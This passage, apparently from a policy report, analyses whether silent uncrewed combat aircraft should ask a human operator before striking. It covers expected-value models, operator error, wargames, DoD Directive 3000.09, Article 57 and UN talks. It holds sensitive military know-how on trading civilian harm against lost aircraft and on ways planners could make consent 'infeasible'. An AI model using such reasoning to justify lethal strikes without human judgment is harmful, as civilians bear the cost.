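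Baker and colleagues compared three ways of valuing that second picture, two of them from a 2006 paper by Girard, Pachter and Chandler, with a simpler rule based on the operator's delay. They ran 100 simulations of each. One of the 2006 methods, based on how much information the picture should add, had the highest raw score, 2.58 against 0.60 for the simple rule. But when they multiplied the score for real targets by ten and the score for false ones by about 1.1, a method using hand-picked values for each outcome came first, with 8.2 points against 7.3. The ranking therefore depended on how much each kind of success counted, as it does in the model of the illustrative mission.

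*Optimal Human–Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* (2016) reports a later experiment with one real operator, who classified objects while software decided when to take a second look and from what height and angle. Together they accepted 5 per cent of false targets and missed 12 per cent of true ones, significantly fewer errors than the operator made without the software.

If the operator in the example achieved those rates at 60 km, and 5 per cent of targets were wrong, asking would be worth about 66 points after allowing for wrongly refused attacks. But the software got those results by sending the drone back for better views, which the aircraft in the example may not be able to do safely.

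Some models let the operator's accuracy vary. In *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop* (2023), the chance of a correct classification depends on how long the drone stays at each target and how soon it returns. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a model in which operators make more mistakes when their workload is high, so the best flight plan depends on how skilled, busy and tired the operator is.

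Fewer studies cover hostile or fast-moving situations. Girard, Dharba and colleagues (2007) accounted for an adversary's responses when deciding how a small drone should use its fuel, in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming for Uncertainty Handling in UAV Operations*. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) calculates how long an uncrewed aircraft should wait for its pilot's delayed commands when another aircraft is dangerously near.

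### The price of the operator's time

The basic rule for consulting an expert is simple. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that it pays when the expected reduction in losses exceeds the fee. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a case in which the fee depends on how many other questions are waiting. In their model, a language model answers questions and can refer doubtful ones to human experts. If h is the chance that its answer is right and E is the cost of an error, it should refer the question only if:

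E × (1 − h) > M

M is the total penalty for one more referral, including the delay it causes to later ones. As the queue grows, the software should accept more of its own answers. When experts couldn't keep up in tests with mathematical and medical questions, a method that accounted for the queue did much better than one that ignored it.

The same effect can change where an aircraft should ask. If requests in the illustrative mission arrive every 40 seconds instead of every 60, the chance of a timely reply at 60 km falls from 93 to 74 per cent. If 5 per cent of targets are wrong, the value of asking there falls from 56.6 to 44.6, slightly below the value of striking without asking. Asking at 150 km still has a value of about 52.8, so the aircraft should ask earlier when the operator is busy.

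Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right and that a late answer is still useful, neither of which holds for an attack. But one problem they identify does apply. The system gets feedback on the software's answers only when an expert reviews them, so if it overestimates the software's accuracy on one kind of answer, it stops referring those answers and the mistake is never discovered. Their method therefore treats the software as unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise. Aircraft that strike without asking would leave similar mistakes undiscovered unless someone investigated the results on the ground.

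### Search munitions

Mistakes have a different consequence for wide-area search munitions, small flying weapons that look for their own targets. Jacques, in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, points out that every attack destroys the munition, so one that attacks a false target can't go on to find a real one. If a munition makes false attacks at random, on average once every 50 square kilometres, it has a 37 per cent chance of searching that much ground without destroying itself by mistake.

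The main choice is the confidence threshold the software must reach before it attacks. A low threshold wastes munitions on false targets, and a high one misses real ones. Kish, Jacques and Pachter, in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated the best threshold from intelligence about the enemy and the sensor's known performance. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, studied the same problem for a real target hidden among false ones. These calculations help set the threshold, but the loss of a munition is a poor measure of the harm caused by hitting a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

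In *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009), twelve men at a US Air Force base controlled 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions of this kind, comparing potential targets with still pictures on a poster. In some trials they assigned each munition themselves, and in others software coordinated the attack. The table gives the average time from selecting the first target to authorising or cancelling the attack.

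| Number of munitions | Software coordinates | Operator assigns each munition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 8 | 36 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 16 | 70 seconds | 105 seconds |

Software made planning faster without changing the number of important targets hit. But the coordinated munitions had to wait until the operator had authorised every attack, and some then took longer routes so they would all arrive together. With 16 munitions, the last attack came an average of 148 seconds after authorisation, compared with 75 seconds when the operator assigned each one.

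The participants made only two false attacks in the whole experiment, too few for Carretta and colleagues to analyse. The study is therefore good evidence that authorising several attacks takes time, but it doesn't establish how many wrong targets an operator would catch. It also didn't include munitions that attacked without authorisation, so it can't be used to measure what was lost by requiring authorisation.

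### Wargames and simulations

No public wargame or simulation appears to have run the same attack with and without a consent requirement to measure the requirement's disadvantages. The available studies measure related things.

*Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Mitchell Institute's wargame found drone wingmen must be able to survive until they reach their launch points. Drones that weren't stealthy enough played little part. This supports the idea that extra exposure before weapons release is dangerous, but it doesn't show how much of that exposure would come from asking permission. Defense One (2024) notes that defence companies sponsor the institute and that its report echoed the Air Force's case for buying the drones.

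In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle that needed a person's authorisation before intercepting an intruding drone on a coast. The software released a mission only while the confirmation of a threat and the authorisation for the same target were both valid. The confirmation expired after 10 seconds, so a later authorisation could not release the mission unless new evidence had confirmed the threat again. This resembles the deadline in the illustrative mission, but the researchers chose the time limits themselves and didn't measure the damage an intruder could do during a delay.

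In Thirtyacre's (2021) *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*, people with air combat experience flew the same simulated dogfights with delays of up to 1.25 seconds between moving the controls and seeing the aircraft respond. In high-speed fights, their average score fell from 0.539 with no delay to 0.133 with the longest. This is strong evidence against flying a dogfight over a slow link. It has little bearing on requests for consent to release weapons, because an aircraft that flies itself can keep manoeuvring while it waits for an answer.

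Military studies that directly compare forms of human control may rely on judgement rather than measurement. *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (Hetherington, 2021), a US Army staff college thesis, used interviews and a case study of American and Chinese forces to compare four types of autonomous aircraft. It recommended prioritising fully autonomous munitions and aircraft with a human "on the loop", but didn't measure how many attacks or aircraft each type would lose.

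A useful wargame would run the same raid under consent, veto and prior authorisation rules, changing nothing else. It would need to include false targets and civilians, because without them, asking for release could only appear to waste time. It would also have to count wrongful strikes as carefully as lost aircraft.

### Operators who make mistakes

The illustrative mission model assumes that the operator never refuses a correct target. If the operator wrongly refused 12 per cent of correct targets, as in the 2016 experiment, the value of asking at 60 km with 5 per cent of targets wrong would fall from 56.6 to about 47. If the wrongful refusal rate rose above about 15 per cent, asking there would be worse than striking without asking.

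An operator who approves everything is worse still, because the aircraft would take all the risks of a request and gain nothing. Asking at 60 km would then be worth about 36 points, compared with 45 for striking without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the operator catches at least 22 per cent of wrong targets, and automation bias makes it unsafe to assume that they will.

Even a careful operator has some reason to lean towards consenting. In the ResQu model, an operator seeking the best result should use a different standard of evidence depending on whether the automation has reported a target, and every request for consent follows such a report. The difficulty is giving the report the right weight without simply accepting it.

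A good decoy can fool both the software and an operator looking at the same picture. If decoys increased the share of wrong targets from 5 to 15 per cent, but the operator caught only 20 per cent of wrong targets at 30 km, the value of asking at that range would be about −18 points. Greater doubt about the target is a reason to ask from closer in only if the closer picture helps the operator resolve it.

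The model also uses the same share of wrong targets at every distance, though the share may change during the approach. The software's confidence may be low at 150 km and very high at 60 km. If fewer than about 3 per cent of targets are still wrong at 60 km, striking without asking scores higher than asking there. This favours looking longer before deciding whether to ask, provided the software's confidence is accurate.

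### Losses that spread to other aircraft

The formula treats each aircraft as if it were alone. When an aircraft asks at 60 km and 5 per cent of targets are wrong, the force loses 20 points if the aircraft is lost, plus about 65 for the attack it would have made. Suppose three other aircraft are making attacks of the same value, and the burst raises each one's chance of being lost by 10 percentage points. That reduces the value of the request by 25.5 points, from 56.6 to about 31, and the force would do better by striking without asking.

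Average losses also don't show how likely a force is to lose several aircraft at once. If four aircraft each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being shot down, the force will lose all four about once in 10,000 raids. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that a single alert leads to the loss of all four, and otherwise none are lost, the force will lose all four about once in ten raids. The average loss is 0.4 aircraft per raid in both cases, but the second is much worse for a commander who needs at least one aircraft to get through.

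### Pricing civilian deaths against aircraft

The most serious objection to the model is that it puts civilian deaths and lost aircraft on the same scale. It weights a wrongful strike 50 times as heavily as the loss of an aircraft. Defense One reported an expected price of about $27 million for one American drone wingman, so a literal reading would value a wrongful strike at $1.35 billion. That figure would be the same whether the strike killed one person or dozens.

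The best choice depends on the invented penalty for a wrongful strike. When 5 per cent of targets are wrong, the best choice is to strike without asking if the penalty is 100 points, ask at 150 km if it is 500, ask at 60 km if it is 1,000, ask at 30 km if it is 5,000, and abort if it is 10,000. A planner could therefore justify any of these five choices by picking a suitable penalty.

The value of the aircraft matters too. If the penalty for losing one were more than about 59 points instead of 20, asking at 150 km would be better than asking at 60 km. Defense Daily's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Offer Potential For More Risk Taking* reports that operators in Air Force simulations have taken risks with drone wingmen that they wouldn't take with crewed aircraft. If they did the same when requesting consent, they could send a drone closer to get a better picture before deciding.

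Software could also set the weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a method for weighing factors such as protecting one's own forces and keeping civilian harm proportionate. It suggests that an autonomous system could run simulated scenarios, derive the weights itself and then decide whether to fire. A person could supply starting values, but the method doesn't require them. The objection is strongest here, because perhaps no one chose how to weigh soldiers' safety against civilians' lives.

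Refusing to use prices doesn't remove the trade-off, however. A commander who asks at 60 km instead of 30 km accepts more wrongful strikes in return for more successful attacks and fewer lost aircraft. The model can show this without adding the outcomes together:

| Illustrative choice, per 1,000 attempted attacks with 5% of targets wrong | Correct strikes | Wrongful strikes | Aircraft lost through asking |
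|---|---|---|---|
| Strike without asking | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Ask at 150 km | 931 | 39 | 20 |
| Ask at 60 km | 795 | 21 | 100 |
| Ask at 30 km | 372 | 6 | 200 |

Asking at 150 km instead of not asking prevents 11 wrongful strikes, but the force makes 19 fewer correct strikes and loses 20 more aircraft. Moving the request from 60 km to 30 km prevents another 15 wrongful strikes, but the force makes 423 fewer correct strikes and loses 100 more aircraft. A commander can weigh the options more honestly with these figures than with a single score, which doesn't show how many people the force expects to harm.

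Another approach is to set a limit on wrongful strikes and compare military costs only among the choices that meet it. A limit of 10 per 1,000 would leave only asking at 30 km or aborting. Someone would still have to defend allowing 10, but couldn't raise the limit just because aircraft had become more expensive. This fits the objection better than a price does, although any limit would have to comply with the law.

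Cheaper aircraft could strengthen the case for asking. Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) argues that expendable wingmen can draw fire and give pilots more time to understand a situation before they strike, and it links that time to the precautions expected under the law. On this view, a force that buys drones because they are expendable has less excuse for attacking with poor information when it could risk one to check whether there are people beside the target.

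## Whether law and policy require the question to be asked

Neither American policy nor the law of armed conflict requires an uncrewed aircraft to request consent before every attack. Both require people to decide what it may attack, and either can require the aircraft to ask or break off the attack. Whether it must do so depends largely on how precisely a person has chosen the target before the aircraft goes silent.

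### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which binds the US armed forces but is not a law. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft that lose contact. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets a person has selected. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected.

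The rule restricted the choice of target but not the moment of release, so the aircraft could still attack a launcher that an operator had chosen before the link failed. Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 worked similarly, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue the attack after losing the radio signal.

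Three senior officials could also approve a system that fell outside the 2012 rule. It's unclear whether the rule covered deliberate radio silence, because an aircraft under emissions control hasn't lost the communications that its own side has chosen not to use.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the sentence but keeps a more general rule that weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

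The equivalent rule in 2012 mentioned only time limits and required weapons to "seek" input. The 2023 text uses "obtain", which is stricter. An aircraft that asks and hears nothing has sought input but hasn't obtained it, so on a plain reading it must break off. The drafters may not have intended that distinction, but it is the closest the 2023 text comes to a rule for an unanswered request.

The rule applies only when the aircraft can't stay within its limits, and people can set those limits narrowly or broadly. Suppose consent in the illustrative mission covers one launcher for 180 seconds. After that, the aircraft must get new input or break off. If the operator had instead selected that launcher for the next two hours, the aircraft could attack it an hour later without calling anyone.

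The 2023 text also does not require the attack to be abandoned after every fault. It lists jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and calls for designs that minimise the chance and consequences of failures. But its glossary, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

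### What the definitions still restrict

Dropping the sentence made only a limited difference, because the definitions have much of the same effect. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator selects the targets.

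An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, such as an aircraft that chooses its own targets and attacks unless the operator vetoes the attack.

An aircraft designed to choose new targets after losing its link would therefore be an autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. This requirement also applies to weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, so it would cover an aircraft that normally waits for consent but strikes if no answer comes.

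| Illustrative case | Category under the 2023 text | Must the aircraft call before release? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects one launcher from a satellite photograph, and the silent aircraft finds and attacks it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The aircraft finds a launcher and attacks only if the operator says yes | Semi-autonomous | Yes, because nobody has selected the target yet |
| The aircraft finds a launcher, asks, and attacks if no answer arrives | Autonomous | It needn't wait for an answer, but senior officials must have approved the system |
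| An operator authorises attacks on any launcher of one model in a large area | Autonomous | No, but senior officials must have approved the system |
| The operator's consent expires before release | Either | Yes, or it must break off |

The 2023 text is tighter than the 2012 version in one respect, because it defines "specific target group." It gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes of targets and particular models of tank. Under the 2012 version, a planner could have described "every launcher of this model" as a group that an operator had selected, and so avoided the senior review.

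The definition still leaves hard cases. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for what they hit.

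A single vehicle can cause the same difficulty. In 20 minutes, the truck in the illustrative mission could drive 18 km, which puts it anywhere in a circle of about 1,000 square kilometres. If the silent aircraft finds a launcher inside that circle, its software must decide whether it is the one the operator selected. If the software wrongly decides that it is, the aircraft will attack a vehicle that no person chose, even though its designers intended it to be semi-autonomous.

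The 2023 text also added an exemption from senior review for operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered only crewed platforms and installations. The new exemption would be hard to justify for an aircraft that commanders sent to find a missile launcher, though a planner might argue that the aircraft is defending itself when it strikes. The exemption also requires that the operator be able to stop the attack before unacceptable damage occurs. An aircraft keeping radio silence can still receive a veto, but its operator has no reason to send one without knowing about the attack.

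### Why neither version requires consent for every strike

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It doesn't require manual control, although it is often taken to mean that a person must approve each shot. A 2018 US government paper quoted in the primer calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

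A commander who has studied the target, the area and the software can therefore exercise the required judgment before the aircraft takes off. The directive has to allow this to cover weapons already in use. It classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, although many of them can't receive a last-minute refusal. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition.

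The Pentagon and its critics agree that the 2023 revision did not change the basic policy. An official quoted by Breaking Defense called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, and called the new text an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons.

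Armed forces can hold themselves to a stricter standard than the directive sets, as the US Air Force did when it promised that a person would decide on every weapons release by its drone wingmen. But such a promise is easy to withdraw, and doing so may require little or no modification to the aircraft. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", although its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to attack. Just Security points out that the drone could plausibly count as autonomous, and that operating procedure as well as design makes it semi-autonomous.

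The United States hasn't disclosed whether it has ever approved an offensive autonomous weapon. Just Security reads the directive as implying that the military doesn't currently authorise any, but found no official statement saying so. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the policy permits such weapons and that senior officials haven't confirmed whether any exist. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but Congress now requires the department to report these waivers to it.

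### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the latest public text is from 2023. It could have made changes privately. The law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but outsiders may not see that notice, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

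The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications or consent before weapons release. Its general instructions call for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but they also require military AI to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. An aircraft under radio silence can receive a correction but can't report what it is doing. The new directive would therefore conflict with emissions control if it applied that definition strictly.

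A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

Others want the revision to look beyond the individual weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for an aircraft that relies on other sensors so that it can stay silent. Suppose software on the ground picks a launcher out of satellite images and sends its position to the aircraft, which finds the launcher and attacks it. The aircraft has attacked only the target it was given, but no person selected that target.

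In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

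A silent aircraft could meet some of these requirements more easily than others. A receiver would let the operator end an attack. The aircraft could store its targeting records and deliver them after landing, though the records would be lost if it were shot down. The monitoring requirement would be the hardest to meet, because the aircraft would have to transmit data. Compliance would depend largely on whether "adequate" monitoring could stop when the aircraft goes silent. The committee approved the draft, but that approval did not make it law.

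### Article 57

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the Pentagon decides. The most relevant rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states, including the United Kingdom, have joined it. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Article 57 places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack":

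- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid harm to civilians or at least minimise it.
- They must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The article also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

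The article does not mention radios or consent, and it sets no time or distance at which people must verify the target. Staff who have studied a bunker for three days may have done everything feasible to verify it before take-off. But nobody has verified a launcher found during the flight unless an earlier human judgment covers it, such as a decision that the software can reliably recognise this type of vehicle in this area.

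If a bus pulls up beside the launcher and the aircraft's software doesn't recognise it, one could argue that the duty to stop the attack never arose, because the danger never became apparent to anyone. This reading would reward a force for sending aircraft that detect less. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, including in the decision to send the aircraft. Planners who know that nobody will be watching have to allow for it, for example by setting an abort rule that the software can apply reliably or by choosing targets that civilians are unlikely to approach.

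The answer also depends on what counts as one attack. If a two-hour patrol against several launchers is a single attack, one decision before take-off could cover every strike. The British disarmament group Article 36 rejects such a broad reading in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), arguing that an attack must have limits in space and time because otherwise the human legal judgment would become too general to mean much.

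### Whether danger to the aircraft can make asking infeasible

Verification is required only where feasible, and a force may lose its aircraft if it makes a request near a defended target. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". A 1980 UN protocol on incendiary weapons uses the same definition. Military considerations therefore count, but the definition doesn't rank them against humanitarian ones.

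The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* accepts that a precaution may be infeasible if it would endanger the mission or increase the risk to a commander's own forces. A radio burst in the illustrative mission could do both, since it might lead to the loss of the aircraft before release and alert defenders to crewed aircraft nearby. Delay can also harm civilians if the launcher is about to fire at a city. The argument for staying silent is much weaker if the burst endangers only one replaceable aircraft.

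The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol warned against defining "feasible" to include everything relevant to the success of military operations, as some governments had wanted, because commanders could use such a broad definition to neglect their duties to civilians. It also stated that planners with even slight doubt about a target must call for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

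The absence of a crew weakens the case for staying silent. During part of the 1999 Kosovo campaign, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect their crews from air defences. The UN tribunal committee that examined the Grdelica train bombing found nothing inherently unlawful in this. It described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute", but added that commanders still had to take practicable measures to tell military targets from civilian ones. An uncrewed aircraft has a weaker claim to the same allowance because its silence doesn't protect a crew on board.

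The aircraft's value still matters in law, because a force may have only a few stealthy aircraft, and losing one could leave later missions without protection. But a precaution can be expensive and still practicable. Armed forces already pay for guided bombs and hours of surveillance partly to reduce harm to civilians. The Lieber Institute argument that expendable aircraft can allow more time for precautions applies here too, and it gets stronger as the aircraft get cheaper.

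Both arguments are about whether the aircraft must ask, and neither establishes that it may attack without asking, because it can break off instead. The word "feasible" limits the duty to verify a target, but not the ban on attacking civilians. Under the protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a similar presumption covers places such as houses and schools. Since 2023, the Pentagon's manual has also included a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. A force may be excused from making a request that is too dangerous, but it still lacks the evidence that the answer would have provided.

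This third position is the most convincing, although it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. The law requires commanders to make a reasonable judgment from the information available to them, not to be certain. A launcher in empty desert whose radar is transmitting a known military signal may need no further check, and an aircraft with suitable prior authorisation could attack it in silence. A parked truck on a residential street is far more doubtful. If asking is the only way to resolve that doubt, the aircraft has to break radio silence or abandon the attack.

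There will often be another way to verify the truck. A satellite or a second drone might do it without any transmission from the attacking aircraft, and nothing in the law favors a request over a photograph. A coded request also verifies nothing if the operator has no other evidence to check it against.

Planners can also make asking infeasible. They might schedule the illustrative request for 30 km, where the operator has only about an even chance of replying in time. If a request at 60 km or a second operator would have solved the problem, they can't fairly claim that there was no time to ask. Article 57 covers the choice of methods as well as the final decision, so its feasibility test also applies during planning. But it doesn't oblige a force to use a relay it doesn't have.

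### Positions on prior authorisation

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new treaty rules on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't demand human consent for every strike. Its 2021 position calls for bans on weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those that target people. It would allow the rest only where no civilians are present and only against certain kinds of target, such as objects that are military by nature. It would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, and require effective human supervision with the ability to intervene in time.

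Prior authorisation could satisfy most of this if it covered, for instance, military radars that are transmitting in an uninhabited area, for 20 minutes. Supervision is more difficult, because the operator could recall a silent aircraft but would have to learn from some other source that a recall was needed.

British policy is more permissive. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", within a wider policy of meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, said this involvement could be supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits. Prior authorisation is therefore compatible with the policy, although BAE designed the Taranis demonstrator to request consent for each attack.

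Some researchers think an early decision can be better than a late one. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. A commander would deliberate before the mission and write down what the weapon may do in which circumstances. The commander could then take responsibility for actions that happen too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay attentive.

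The proposal addresses a weakness of late requests. An operator with 40 seconds and a cropped picture may think less carefully than staff who have had two days. A written directive would also show who accepted which risks. But the medical comparison is imperfect, because patients risk their own lives, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their agreement. A patient also has a doctor at the bedside who can recognise that the situation isn't the one the document was written for, whereas a silent aircraft would have to rely on software to do this.

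The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on these weapons, wants a human to have control at the time of the attack. In a 2014 statement to UN delegates, it set out three minimum conditions. A commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to anything that has changed since planning. They must take an active part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target and the likely harm. They must also be able to suspend or abort the attack rapidly.

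Prior authorisation fails the first condition as soon as the aircraft goes silent, unless another sensor is watching the target. Many hurried requests would fail too, because an operator who sees one small picture and has 40 seconds to answer has neither full awareness nor much time to think. The standard would also rule out weapons that armed forces have used for decades, including cruise missiles that nobody can redirect or stop after launch. Its supporters might accept this, but few governments with such missiles would.

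The disagreement is partly about how quickly the important facts can change. People deliberating the day before can judge well whether a structure is a command bunker, but they can't know whether a family will be standing outside. An advance directive could require the aircraft to break off if it detects people nearby, but this relies on the software to detect them.

According to The Cove, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO's principles instead refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Supporters of either phrase could still disagree about whether a person may exercise that control or judgment before the aircraft goes silent.

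### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to begin drafting rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, published that month by The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also opposed binding rules. The forum works by consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a few opponents can weaken or block a text.

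Earlier work in the talks suggests how the rules might deal with lost contact. In a 2023 report, the group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits work without a radio link, since an aircraft can check its own clock and position and stop attacking when its time runs out or it reaches the edge of its permitted area. Some governments have also proposed mechanisms that make a weapon deactivate or destroy itself. A time limit would help if a recall couldn't get through, although it wouldn't prevent a mistake made before the time ran out.

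A requirement that operators be able to intervene at any moment would be much harder to meet. Even an aircraft that listens constantly might not receive an order through jamming. Negotiators could allow for this by requiring the aircraft to break off when it stops receiving a regular signal from its operator.

They could also adopt the American sentence from 2012, which barred an uncrewed aircraft from attacking new targets after it lost contact. They would have to extend it to cases where the aircraft's own side has switched off communications, as in the illustrative mission.
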